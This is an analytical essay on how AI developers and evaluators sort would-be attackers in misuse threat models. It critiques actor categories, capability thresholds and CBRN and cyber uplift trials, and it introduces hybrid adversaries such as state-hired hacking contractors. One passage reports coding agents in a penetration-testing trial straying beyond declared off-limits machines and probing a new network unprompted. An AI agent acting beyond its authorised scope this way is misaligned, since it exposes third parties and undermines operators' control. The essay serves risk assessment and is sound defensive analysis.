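# Hybrid adversaries and the limits of actor categories in AI misuse threat models

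## How AI misuse assessments sort attackers

In an AI misuse assessment, assessors try to determine who might use a model to cause serious harm, mainly through biological or chemical weapons or large cyberattacks, and how much the model would help them. They work at AI companies, research institutes and government agencies, and usually do the assessment before a company releases the model. They seldom have a particular attacker in mind, so they consider types of attackers, such as novices, criminals and states. Assessors choose their tests, and companies their safeguards, based on what they expect each type to be able and willing to do.

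Some attackers belong to more than one type. In 2017 the US Justice Department charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, and two hackers working with them over a campaign that took data on at least 500 million Yahoo accounts. One of the hackers, Alexsey Belan, was already on the FBI's list of most wanted cybercriminals, and according to the indictment he used the same access to search mailboxes for gift-card and credit-card numbers. An assessor who files Belan under only "criminal" or only "state" misses either the state's part in the operation or the private theft.

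### Threat models, uplift and thresholds

A threat model describes who might cause a harm, by what steps and with what resources. AI developers use threat models to write their frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie dangerous abilities to required safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large developers, reports in its guide *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that every member firm has published such a framework and counts advanced cyberattacks among its key risks. According to the Forum, analysts usually start from the worst outcomes and write scenarios that specify the attacker, the weakness and the stages of the attack. They then look for the stages where attackers normally get stuck, since a model's help matters most there.

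Suppose fifty amateurs a year try to break into the control systems of a water utility, and each has a 2 per cent chance of success. On average, one succeeds each year. A new model that explains error messages and writes attack code raises the chance to 6 per cent. The *uplift* is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, speed or scale over what existing tools allow, here four percentage points. The *marginal risk* is the expected harm added by releasing the model, here two more break-ins a year multiplied by the damage each one does. If a free model already gets amateurs to 5 per cent, the uplift shrinks to one point and the new model adds only half a break-in a year. A *capability threshold* is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer has promised more safeguards. The developer here might have promised not to release any model that takes amateurs past 5 per cent in testing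 unless it had built filters against such use.

A test of the model can supply the 2 and the 6. It cannot supply the fifty.

Developers also differ on what to compare a model with. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. For novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) take into account what other available models already offer, and Google adds that if those models are as capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. With a fixed baseline, a dangerous ability still counts as dangerous however many companies sell it. If the baseline moves, each release makes the next look less harmful,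 and developers who all reason this way could together release abilities that none of them would have released alone.

The Frontier Model Forum explains why capability thresholds have become the most common kind. Capabilities can at least be tested. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but is a poor guide to danger. Thresholds based on risk itself would be the most direct, but nobody can estimate the risk reliably. Thresholds based on outcomes, meaning how much a model contributes to a particular disaster, need scenarios that are hard to define.

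Setting a limit on risk requires an estimate of how many people would attempt an attack. A developer who sets a capability threshold can avoid stating that number by naming a type of attacker whom the model must not help too much. This category implies a rough guess at how many such people exist and how many of them would try.

### Novice, criminal, state

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written by Carter Musheno for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an actor's ability to cause harm in terms of a gate and a ladder. The gate is the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor, and the ladder is everything the actor can use to reach it: expertise, money, materials, staff and authority. A state already has much of the ladder, while a novice has almost none of it. AI adds rungs, but the same rungs may be enough for one actor to reach the gate and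 still leave another far below it, because a model that explains uranium enrichment doesn't supply centrifuges.

AI misuse assessments often sort attackers into novices, criminals and states. These categories roughly describe how capable attackers are at the start and guess whether they want to become more capable. The novice has some technical education, little money and no organisation, wants to cause mass harm, and is held back only by lack of ability. The criminal is skilled in one line of work, has money from earlier crimes and wants more, and avoids acts that would provoke a major international police response. The state has specialists, laboratories and large budgets, pursues political and military ends, and fears retaliation. An analyst who uses one of these categories in a threat model therefore makes assumptions about skill, resources, motive and restraint all at once, usually without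 arguing for any of them separately.

Irregular's *Threat Models* (2024), a chart from a company that tests AI models for security risks, mixes skill with type of organisation. Its rows are supposed to rank expertise, from a non-technical person through a technical non-expert, a niche expert and a cybersecurity expert to "nation-state level", and its example of a niche expert is a cybercrime organisation. But nation-states and crime rings are kinds of organisation, not degrees of skill. The chart also lists what AI might add at each level. With AI, a technical non-expert could run an attack from start to finish, and a cybersecurity expert could run an "APT" (advanced persistent threat), a long, covert intrusion of the kind analysts associate with state agencies. By Irregular's own account, then, AI uplift can move a person from one type of attacker to the next.

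The three figures rest on the assumption that most actors who are willing to cause harm lack the ability, while most of those with the ability are restrained. Developers rarely state this assumption, though the Frontier Model Forum comes close. It reports that most cyber thresholds concern low-skilled attackers and that frameworks generally leave out highly skilled and well-resourced groups. Such groups may gain less from the tools at first, and they may pay more attention to international norms. The forum adds that they could also do great harm, which means that the case for leaving them out depends mostly on their restraint.

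The assumption that the actors most able to cause mass harm are the least willing is a reasonable first guess. Few people with a doctorate in virology want to start an epidemic, and governments that could do a great deal of damage mostly refrain. If the guess is right, the main danger of a new model is that it gives people who already want to cause harm the ability to do so. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy justified its novice threshold on the grounds that such a capability could greatly increase the number of actors able to do this kind of damage, with no clear reason to expect defences to improve to match. OpenAI likewise describes the danger of helping novices as more frequent terror attacks by non-state actors using known agents. But the assumption is about averages, so it offers no guidance on a group that is willing to cause mass harm and also has laboratory resources comparable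 to a state's.

### RAND's five tiers

RAND, an American policy research institute, has a finer scale, which several AI companies have borrowed from. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, considers who might steal a model's weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. It sorts possible attempts into five tiers by the attacker's operational capacity.

| Tier | Kind of operation | People | Time | Budget |
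|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | About ten | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | About 100 | About a year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | About 1,000 | Several years | Up to $1 billion |

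The budget grows a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and again from OC4 to OC5, but tenfold at each of the other two steps. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, points out that RAND's team considered knowledge and infrastructure as well as money, people and time. For example, the lone professional of OC2 is proficient in information security and owns some equipment.

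Each tier describes the effort behind a single operation, as the names of the top two show. One intelligence agency could run a standard operation at OC4 and a top-priority one at OC5 in the same month, and might spend no more than an OC2 budget on a target it hardly cares about. A criminal whom a state lends people and infrastructure for one job would therefore move up the scale for that job and back down afterwards. The tiers also don't specify motive or restraint. OC3 includes both the crime syndicate and the disgruntled employee, who have little in common except that defending against either takes about the same effort.

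In practice, writers tend to blur the distinction. One passage that Zhang collected, from Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, refers to "RAND OC3 groups", as if the tier were a fixed trait of the group.

### The attackers in company frameworks

Zhang went through the frameworks of twelve developers as they stood on 21 April 2026 and copied out every description of an attacker connected with cyberattacks or CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons. The twelve are the companies that appear in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research non-profit that tracks such documents.

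Companies' descriptions of attackers vary a great deal. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, gives the fullest description, of a malicious actor at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate who, with three months and $1 million of computing, has a good chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Amazon describes "a non-subject matter expert" for weapons and a moderately skilled person with an undergraduate's understanding of the field for cyberattacks. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, refers to an individual with "only introductory biology experience" and elsewhere only to "a determined actor". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker in either domain, and Anthropic and xAI describe none for cyberattacks.

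Zhang objects to the vaguer entries on practical grounds. Evaluators often let a model attempt a task many times and count a success if any attempt works, so the result can depend on how many attempts they allow. Five might suit an attacker with a week and a small budget, while a hundred might suit one with months to spare. Terms such as "well-resourced", "expert" and "medium-skilled" do not settle which number to use. Several developers, including Meta and OpenAI, say that their tests should match what realistic attackers would do, but nobody can check this until the company says which attackers it means.

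Published wording is only partial evidence of what a company does internally. Microsoft, for example, describes risk models, developed with outside experts, that rank scenarios and threat actors and guide its testing. Those models may well be more precise than its public thresholds. A bigger gap exists among developers outside the twelve, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax. They release weights for anyone to download, which cannot be undone, and Zhang found that they have largely not published descriptions of the attackers they worry about.

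Several of the frameworks have changed since the survey or shortly before it. Anthropic's policy reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, and Google's framework reached version 3.1 on 17 April. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* also dates from April, and Microsoft's current edition from February. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI also published a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

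| Developer | Source of the wording | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Lower threshold: people with "basic technical backgrounds". Upper: "a well-resourced team" | No attacker named |
| OpenAI | OpenAI, version 2, and OpenAI, May 2026 | High: "novice" actors. Critical: "an expert", or the model working without human intervention | None in the 2025 thresholds; "small organizations" in the middle tier of the 2026 document |
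| Google DeepMind | Zhang, quoting version 3.0 of September 2025 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Well-resourced state actors" |
| Meta | Zhang, quoting version 2.0 of April 2026 | From "small cells of low or moderate skill actors" to "a well-resourced group of high-skilled actors" | No attacker; the yardstick is work that takes human expert teams a month or more |
| Microsoft | Zhang, quoting the edition of February 2025 | A "medium-skilled actor" with a STEM education; an expert at PhD level | From "a low-skilled actor" to "a well-resourced and expert actor" |

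Nearly all of these words concern skill or money. Motive hardly appears, except where OpenAI mentions terrorists elsewhere in its framework. Restraint appears only where Anthropic says that safeguards at the upper levels should reflect the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible governance regime, meaning rules that enforce Anthropic's own safety recommendations. Otherwise, readers infer motive and restraint from familiar stereotypes of attackers.

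Criminals are almost absent from the five documents. OpenAI mentions "professional hackers", again outside its thresholds, and none of the five has a separate threshold for the profit-seeking gangs that occupy corporate security teams day to day. One reason may be the size of the harm considered. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which few gangs have an interest in causing. The legal document covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, which a ransomware crew could plausibly cause. In that document, OpenAI also added "small organizations" to a cyber threshold that had previously named no attacker. Which types of attacker matter depends partly on how much harm the company requires before a threshold applies.

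Anthropic's threshold for help with CBRN weapons first referred to state programs, but later versions describe teams by their resources and expertise. In the change log to its policy, Anthropic (2026) records that in March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" to develop such weapons. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 the company said it could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model gave such help. By April the example had become "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic revised the threshold again in May to track the threat it had in mind more closely, and the July version describes a well-resourced team that uses the model in place of one of a small number of world-leading specialists. A footnote specifies that the team has millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates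 from top programmes. This threshold handles mixed cases better, because a private laboratory with military money and a sect that hires chemists both fit the description of the team, though neither is obviously a state programme.

### When a model crosses only the novice threshold

Anthropic has two thresholds for biological weapons. A model that can guide a biology graduate through making a known pathogen, but cannot replace the rare specialist who could design a new one, has crossed only the lower threshold.

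For a model between the two thresholds, Anthropic promises to maintain what it calls ASL-3 protections: automated filters on what users ask and what the model answers, exemptions from the filters for trusted users, constant attempts to break the safeguards, and security controls. Its separate recommendation for the whole industry is that developers show convincingly that their model does not much raise the odds of "individual users and relatively small teams" causing a catastrophe, and that they guard against opportunistic theft of the weights. The recommended safeguards need to make reliable circumvention unlikely even for well-funded and well-staffed attackers only when a model reaches the upper threshold. Below that threshold, a developer can follow the recommendation in full without having shown that its filters would stop a team of twenty with a good laboratory. The reasoning must be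 that such a team gains little from the model.

OpenAI's requirements rise more steeply between levels. If a model reaches High in biology, the threshold for helping novices, OpenAI may still release it with good enough safeguards. If it reaches Critical, the threshold for helping experts, the company must halt further development until it has determined what safeguards would be adequate. Whom a model helps can therefore decide whether its development continues. Microsoft ties its protection of model weights to similar levels. A high-risk model gets security meant to withstand most cybercrime groups and insiders, and Microsoft reserves its strongest measures for models rated critical.

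Assessments can also use actor types to infer one kind of danger from another. In the September 2025 text that Zhang quotes, Google DeepMind reasoned that the low to medium resourced actors who would gain most from a model's help with CBRN weapons are unlikely to be a substantial threat to its weights at the level of OC3. On this reasoning, the weights need less protection than they would against more skilled intruders. The inference is sensible if the people seeking weapons and the skilled intruders are separate groups. It fails if a capable hacking group works for them or sells to them, and no measurement of the model would reveal that connection.

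Cyber thresholds follow this pattern less and less. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers have converged on two concerns: help for non-experts, and attacks that a model carries out from end to end without a human attacker. The second concern is no longer hypothetical. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, that its Astra model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without step-by-step human guidance. If the safeguards fail to stop a user, the model supplies most of the skill that used to separate a novice from a state agency. The two still differ in motive, money and restraint, which are the parts of the old labels that the frameworks describe least.

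### Why assessors keep the categories

There are good reasons to keep using types, the most immediate being that uplift studies take a lot of resources. They need participants, time, supervision and sometimes a laboratory. Rating skill, resources, motive and restraint at just three levels each gives 81 possible attackers, and no developer will run 81 trials for each new model. A developer that tests people with a first degree in biology, and then perhaps a handful of specialists, covers only two of those profiles but can finish before the release date. Even Zhang, who would replace the labels with six separately rated attributes, wants evaluators to use those attributes to choose which profiles to test, so a few cases would still stand for many.

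Sorting attackers by type also helps set priorities. Anthropic puts the specialists whose help a novel weapon would otherwise require at a small number, for example hundreds. Tens of millions of people have an undergraduate science degree. Even if only a minute fraction of each group is malicious, a model that makes the second group dangerous raises the risk far more than one that speeds up the first, at least for known agents. A safety team with limited staff is therefore right to start with the second group. The order is less clear for novel agents that could cause a pandemic, because a single successful attack could outweigh all other harms.

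Actor categories also let companies describe risks in terms the public can understand. A legislator or journalist can understand the statement "This model could help someone with a science degree make a known chemical weapon" and hold a company to it, but can't do the same with a set of six ratings. This matters more now that companies write their tiers into documents with legal force behind them, as OpenAI does for California and the EU. CSIS also relies on actor categories when it calls on US agencies to develop tests that compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can each do with and without a model.

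Categories that combine skill, money and organisation are probably about right for much of the attacker population. These traits tend to go together, if only because money buys skill, and a label is a useful summary as long as they do. How well a category works therefore depends on how common the exceptions are and whether they account for a disproportionate share of the harm.

### Hybrid adversaries

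A hybrid adversary is an actor whose skill, resources, motive or protection come from more than one of these categories. One kind is the *contractor*, a private firm or person whom a government pays to hack, spy, influence opinion or build tools. Another is the *proxy*, a non-state group that a state directs, supports or knowingly tolerates because its acts serve the state. Belan, as the indictment describes him, comes close to being a proxy. *Moonlighting* is when people in state service use their skills, tools or access for private gain, without orders. Some scientists and weapons engineers have both civilian and military ties, and may carry knowledge from one side to the other. Many hybrids have a *patron*, the state or client that pays, directs or shields them. Company policies already mention some of these actors. When Anthropic amended its policy in May 2025, it excluded "state-compromised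 insiders", employees under a foreign government's influence, from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. In the July 2026 version, a recommendation for models that can automate research covers teams of users "backed by top-tier states".

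## Whom uplift studies test and whom their results describe

Experiments can partly answer whether a hybrid adversary gains more from a model than a novice or a state does. Zhang lists three main ways of testing for misuse: automated tests; red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help out of a model; and uplift trials, in which people attempt a task with or without the model. All three involve assumptions about the attacker, which are easiest to see in an uplift trial because researchers must choose who will stand in for the attacker and what to give them.

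### How a trial fixes the attacker

Amazon ran one of the largest trials so far on an unreleased model, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial in enough detail to follow from start to finish.

The study set the attacker's skill level through its recruitment criteria. Participants in the biology scenario had to have passed at least one college course in the life sciences but could not have a degree in the field. More than 2,000 people registered for the study, and 527 took part.

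The organisers then randomly divided the people in each field into three groups, most with about 45 people. One group planned an attack with ordinary internet search, and another planned with the model. The third used internet search on the first day and revised its plans with the model on a second day. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference between them is most likely due to the model, but it doesn't make the participants resemble attackers.

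The task set the budget, the time limit and whether the attacker worked alone. Each participant read about a page on the person they were to imitate. In three of the four fields, this was a lone extremist with $7,500 who wanted to harm at least 100 people at a public event. In the nuclear scenario, it was a black-market smuggler with $75,000. Participants had six hours to write a first plan and four to revise it.

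Scientists and security specialists scored the plans without knowing which came from model users. The organisers asked them to make allowances for brief notes, since a real attacker might have weeks or months to fill in the detail. The team then compared the groups, counting a gain as material only if it was statistically significant and came to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for new and revised plans alike.

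Only the radiological plans met that test. Experts still rated 69 per cent of the model's instruction in chemistry as expert-level, and 19 per cent in biology, where the team saw the least cause for concern. A model can evidently teach well without making a beginner's plan much better. Amazon then changed the model's training and filters, and when the team checked again, the model no longer met the test in any field.

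These findings apply to a person with a little scientific background, a small budget and a day or two to plan alone. They don't extend to a group that includes a working chemist. Gupta and colleagues deliberately excluded skilled people, arguing that such people could already plan an attack, so including them would mix existing ability with the model's help and inflate the result. They add that company frameworks mostly cover people whom a model newly enables.

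The worry that skilled participants would have inflated the results is hard to follow, because with skilled people in both groups, the comparison would have subtracted what they already knew, just as it does for beginners. Company frameworks do name novices in their thresholds, but this makes the evidence circular, since evaluators recruit novices to match the thresholds and the published results then cover novices.

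### Novices on paper and at the bench

In 2024, RAND and OpenAI ran trials with the models of the time and found no statistically significant help with planning a biological attack, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Later trials on paper tasks have found much more help.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley, tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate as those with internet search alone. Accuracy was about 5 per cent with search alone and over 17 per cent with the models. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had an expert comparison. Those experts had 15 to 30 minutes a question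 and no models, so the comparison doesn't show what an expert with a model could do.

Ten of the participants came from fields such as English and philosophy and answered the written questions. Another 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds, could program, and did the longer coding tasks. All were novices in biology, but some had experience testing language models. They could represent a clever outsider at the planning stage, or the programmer in a group that has not yet found a biologist, but not anyone who has to make the plan work in a laboratory.

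The models gave no advantage on one long virology problem. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because the organisers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and models help most with finding the right literature. The human participants' prompt was also accidentally missing a required section, so the result is shaky. If Zhang and colleagues are right about the cause, a graduate student who already knows what to read would gain less on this task than the headline figure suggests.

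Other paper trials show similar or larger effects. CSIS cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people with only the internet. The comparison group matters as much as the participants. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a planning trial in which ten novices used a new model, Beam, and ten used an existing one, Kimi K3. This design suits decisions about marginal risk, but a small gap between the groups could mean either that neither model helps or that both help a great deal.

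The effect nearly disappears in laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which the research group Active Site gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. Their tasks together modeled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless stand-ins. Participants got goals but no protocols, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Half could use the leading models, with safety filters off, as well as the internet, while the rest had only the internet.

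Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In cell culture, 69 per cent of the model group succeeded against 55 per cent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Model users also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimate that a model multiplies success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

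Only nine people finished, so the trial was unlikely to detect a difference in the main result. The team had expected success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates the team observed, the trial had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. When almost everyone fails a task, useful help is hard to distinguish from useless help, which statisticians call a floor effect.

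The attacker in this trial is also unusual. The organisers blocked email and messaging and barred participants from posting on forums, so nobody could ask a colleague for help. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real amateur would have to find. Few lone amateurs have such a laboratory, and most people who do also have colleagues to ask. The closest match is probably a student or junior employee who has unsupervised access to a workplace laboratory and has to keep the project secret. That person is already a hybrid by the usual categories, because they have a novice's skill and an institution's equipment.

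### Why uplift need not follow skill

Uplift may be greatest for people with intermediate skill, particularly if they lack just one of the several skills a task requires. Beginners have the most to learn, but a floor effect can hide or prevent their gains, because help with one step does little for someone who will fail at the next. Highly skilled people can show a ceiling effect, where they already do the task so well that the model has nothing to add.

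In an invented example, an attack has three stages, each requiring a different skill: designing the weapon, making it and delivering it. All three stages must succeed, and success at one doesn't affect the chance of success at the others. A person trained for a stage has a 90 per cent chance of completing it, and an untrained person has a 10 per cent chance. The AI model raises any chance below 40 per cent to 40 per cent and leaves higher chances unchanged. Multiplying the three chances gives the overall chances of success below.

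| Invented attacker | Chance without the model | Chance with the model | Gain in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 0.1% | 6.4% | 6.3 | 64 |
| One skill | 0.9% | 14.4% | 13.5 | 16 |
| Two skills | 8.1% | 32.4% | 24.3 | 4 |
| All three skills | 72.9% | 72.9% | 0 | 1 |

The attacker with two skills gains almost four times as many percentage points as the complete novice, although the novice gains by far the most when measured as a ratio. The number of extra successful attacks depends on the percentage points, so half-trained groups can pose a greater danger even when the ratio for novices is striking.

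The pattern depends on what the model can supply. If the missing skill is bench work, and the model raises the chance of success at that stage only from 10 to 15 per cent, the two-skill attacker's overall chance rises from 8.1 to about 12.2 per cent, a gain of four points. If the model also improves a trained person's chance at each stage from 90 to 95 per cent, the overall chance for an attacker with all three skills rises from 72.9 to 85.7 per cent, a gain of nearly 13 points and about twice the novice's. If a patron lends the two-skill group the specialist it lacks, the group moves to the bottom row, where the model adds nothing under the original assumptions.

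Real trials can't yet confirm or rule out this pattern. Hong and colleagues tested whether prior biology experience changed a model's effect on participants' performance in cell culture, and found no sign that it did. But 84 per cent of their participants scored in the lowest third of the experience scale, so they were mostly comparing beginners with slightly more experienced beginners.

### What trained people gain

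A sceptic could accept all this and still ignore hybrids, reasoning that most hybrids already include skilled people. If skilled people gain little from a new model, it barely changes the danger hybrids pose.

The best support for this view comes from an old cyber trial, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024). Participants attempted one hacking challenge with internet access and then another with a language model as well. Inexperienced attackers completed 22 per cent more phases with the model, and highly skilled ones completed 6 per cent fewer. Neither result is solid, because the difference in completion rates was not statistically significant, and practice could explain some of the novices' improvement, since everyone used the model on the second challenge.

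A trial from November 2026 points the other way. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues recruited 40 people with experience of penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission). They paired people of similar experience, randomly chose one of each pair to use a coding agent running on a DeepSeek model, and gave everyone eight hours on identical copies of a network. Experts scored the weaknesses each person found and demonstrated. Participants with the agent averaged 66 points and those without it averaged 27. The agent user scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs.

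The team also ran the agent once with no human. It scored 76 points, more than the average assisted participant, but never got beyond the outer network. Thirteen of the 20 people with the agent found weaknesses on the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without it. Most of these experienced people couldn't get inside alone, and neither could the agent, but together they usually could. Some of the human help was simple. For example, when the agent got stuck on one application, a participant told it to go back to another.

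The best hackers may gain less from the agent. The top score, 158, went to someone working without it, and two unassisted participants got in through a gateway that nobody with the agent exploited. The averages combine everyone from people with some project experience to veterans of real-world attack exercises, so they don't show whether the best hackers gain less.

These participants were skilled, worked alone and used a commercially available tool, so they could plausibly represent a contractor or a state hacker moonlighting for a day. They do not represent well a team with its own malware and months to work. They also had permission, so they didn't have to worry about the police.

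Yu and colleagues told everyone in the trial which machines were off limits. Fifteen of the 20 people using the agent went outside those limits, compared with two of the 20 working alone. In some cases, the agent found a new network and started testing it unprompted. A threat model that assumes a state's contractors will stay within their orders may therefore need revising once the contractors use agents, even if their motives haven't changed.

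In biology, most of the evidence on trained people comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. In April 2026 Anthropic reported on more than a dozen specialists who probed its Claude Mythos Preview model for help with catastrophic weapons. Their median rating of its help, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 2, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Nobody gave it a 4, the rating for insights that only a world-leading expert could offer. Several said the model helped most where the user knew least, as one would expect of people missing one skill. One of them warned that users may also miss errors outside their own field.

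The same card reports a controlled trial with biologists who had doctorates but no background in weapons or defence. They had 16 hours to write a full protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and graders checked for 18 errors that would each ruin the procedure. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, against 6.6 for ten people using the older Claude Opus 4.6, and they did significantly better than six people with only the internet. None of them produced a complete protocol. Most frameworks would call these people experts, yet they still had much room to improve. The results are noisy, though. Users of the even older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than the Opus 4.6 users, perhaps because they could spread the work over four days instead of three.

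Ten similar biologists then tried to plan a new kind of biological catastrophe with the model's help, and graders judged no plan to be both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. The weapons and virology specialists in the red-teaming exercise, however, consistently reached largely feasible scenarios. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model multiplies abilities people already have. It may, but no specialists worked without the model for comparison, and some of the gap must come from what they already knew.

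By June, Anthropic was testing Claude Mythos 5 with five mixed teams of three. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. Apart from their motives, these teams look more like a hybrid adversary than any other participants in the published trials. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least in acquiring and producing the agent, but their plans all had critical gaps.

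The most suggestive result comes from a benign exercise with the same model. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to work out how to protect crops from an engineered plant disease. Three were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders thought the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. With only six pairs, and none of them working without the model, we cannot tell how much of the specialists' usual lead the model erased. But people with broad training who lacked one speciality did as well as those who had it, which fits the two-skill row of the invented example.

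In its chemistry tests, Anthropic found that the model provided more capability to users with more expertise. This seems to contradict the April remark that the model helps most where the user knows least, but both can be true if they concern different quantities. A better chemist gets better work out of the model and so ends up further ahead, but the same chemist's improvement over what they could do alone may still be largest in a subject they never studied.

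Uplift results are easy to misread because developers use "non-expert" to mean different things. Anthropic describes a trial with chemists who hold doctorates as "non-expert" because the chemists had no background in weapons. Except in the nuclear scenario, Amazon's non-experts had taken a college course but had not finished a degree. Two developers could therefore report the same uplift for non-experts even though one group had far more scientific education than the other.

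The sceptic's premise therefore looks weak. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 can't replace most world-class specialists, but that it can probably speed up a well-resourced expert team working on a new biological weapon and materially improve the team's chances of success. The tests behind that judgement were small, Anthropic ran most of them itself, and several relied on participants' own impressions. None included a full state weapons programme, which might gain less because it already employs such specialists.

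### Attackers whom nobody recruits

No published trial has tested a group much like a sect with two good microbiologists, plenty of money, a private reason to cause mass death and evening access to a sympathiser's laboratory. Anthropic's teams had a similar mix of skills but worked only on paper. Active Site's participants had a laboratory but worked alone and had little skill. Combining the two results would not show how much AI would help such a sect, because help that is large on paper can be small in the laboratory, and nobody has measured how much of that loss two trained microbiologists would avoid.

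Recruiting people with an attacker's motive is even harder. Reading a page about an extremist's life may help a student write a more realistic plan, but it won't make the student persist for a year. In the Active Site trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions, even though they were paid, whereas a committed group might keep going. But participants in all these trials also have an easier task than real attackers, who must buy materials without attracting notice and hide their work from neighbours and police. The first difference could lead the trials to underestimate what real attackers can do, and the second could lead them to overestimate it. No one knows which error is larger.

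In some trials, the scoring depends on whether the attacker has protection from the authorities. Gupta and colleagues asked security specialists how likely the authorities were to stop each plot at each stage. That question makes sense for a lone extremist, but the same plan would deserve a very different score if it came from a group that the local security service had decided to leave alone.

Results also age quickly. Active Site's participants used models from mid-2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside evaluation of one of Anthropic's later assessments, warns that slow tests graded by experts may become impractical or outdated, and calls for new automated ones. Developers already rely on such tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 lists only automated evaluations under biological results. Automated tests are quick to repeat and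 need no participants, but their scores don't show which attackers a model would help. An analyst still has to decide who lacks the skill the model demonstrated.

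## Contractors who hack or spy for governments

A government that lacks hackers, translators or software engineers can hire a contractor, which may be a company with a hundred employees or a single consultant. To place a contractor in a threat model, an analyst needs to know who chooses its targets, who owns its tools, how it gets paid and what it may sell to other customers. An intelligence agency or criminal gang usually decides all of this itself, but a contractor and its client divide these decisions between them, in ways that vary.

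The best-documented example is Anxun Information Technology, a Chinese company known as i-Soon. In February 2024 someone posted more than 570 of its internal files, images and chat messages on GitHub. In March 2025 US prosecutors unsealed an indictment of eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers. Fortune (2025) noted that earlier reporting on the leak had mostly found hacking of Asian governments. The indictment added many American targets, including dissidents, a religious organisation and a newspaper. All ten defendants were at large when prosecutors announced the charges, and nobody has yet proved the charges in court. A Chinese embassy spokesman, quoted in Newser's *US Charges 12 Chinese Nationals in Global Cybercrime*, called them a "smear". But the company's own files support much of what prosecutors allege about how it did business.

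### How i-Soon did business

Most of i-Soon's customers were offices of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence service, or the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. According to the Justice Department's *Sealed Indictment*, the company worked with at least 43 of the two ministries' bureaus, some of which operated independently of one another. At times it had over 100 employees. Its revenue in 2021 was in the tens of millions of dollars, and its executives expected that to reach about $75 million by 2025.

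The first part of *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024), by Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, reconstructs a typical job from the leaked files. The client named a target and the information it wanted. i-Soon studied the target's defences, drafted a plan, put together a team and chose or wrote the tools. The team broke in, took the agreed data and looked for anything else of use. Afterwards, i-Soon gave the client technical support. In a sales presentation, the company advertised teams of more than 70 people, with one group for research, three for breaking in and one for support, though it may have exaggerated.

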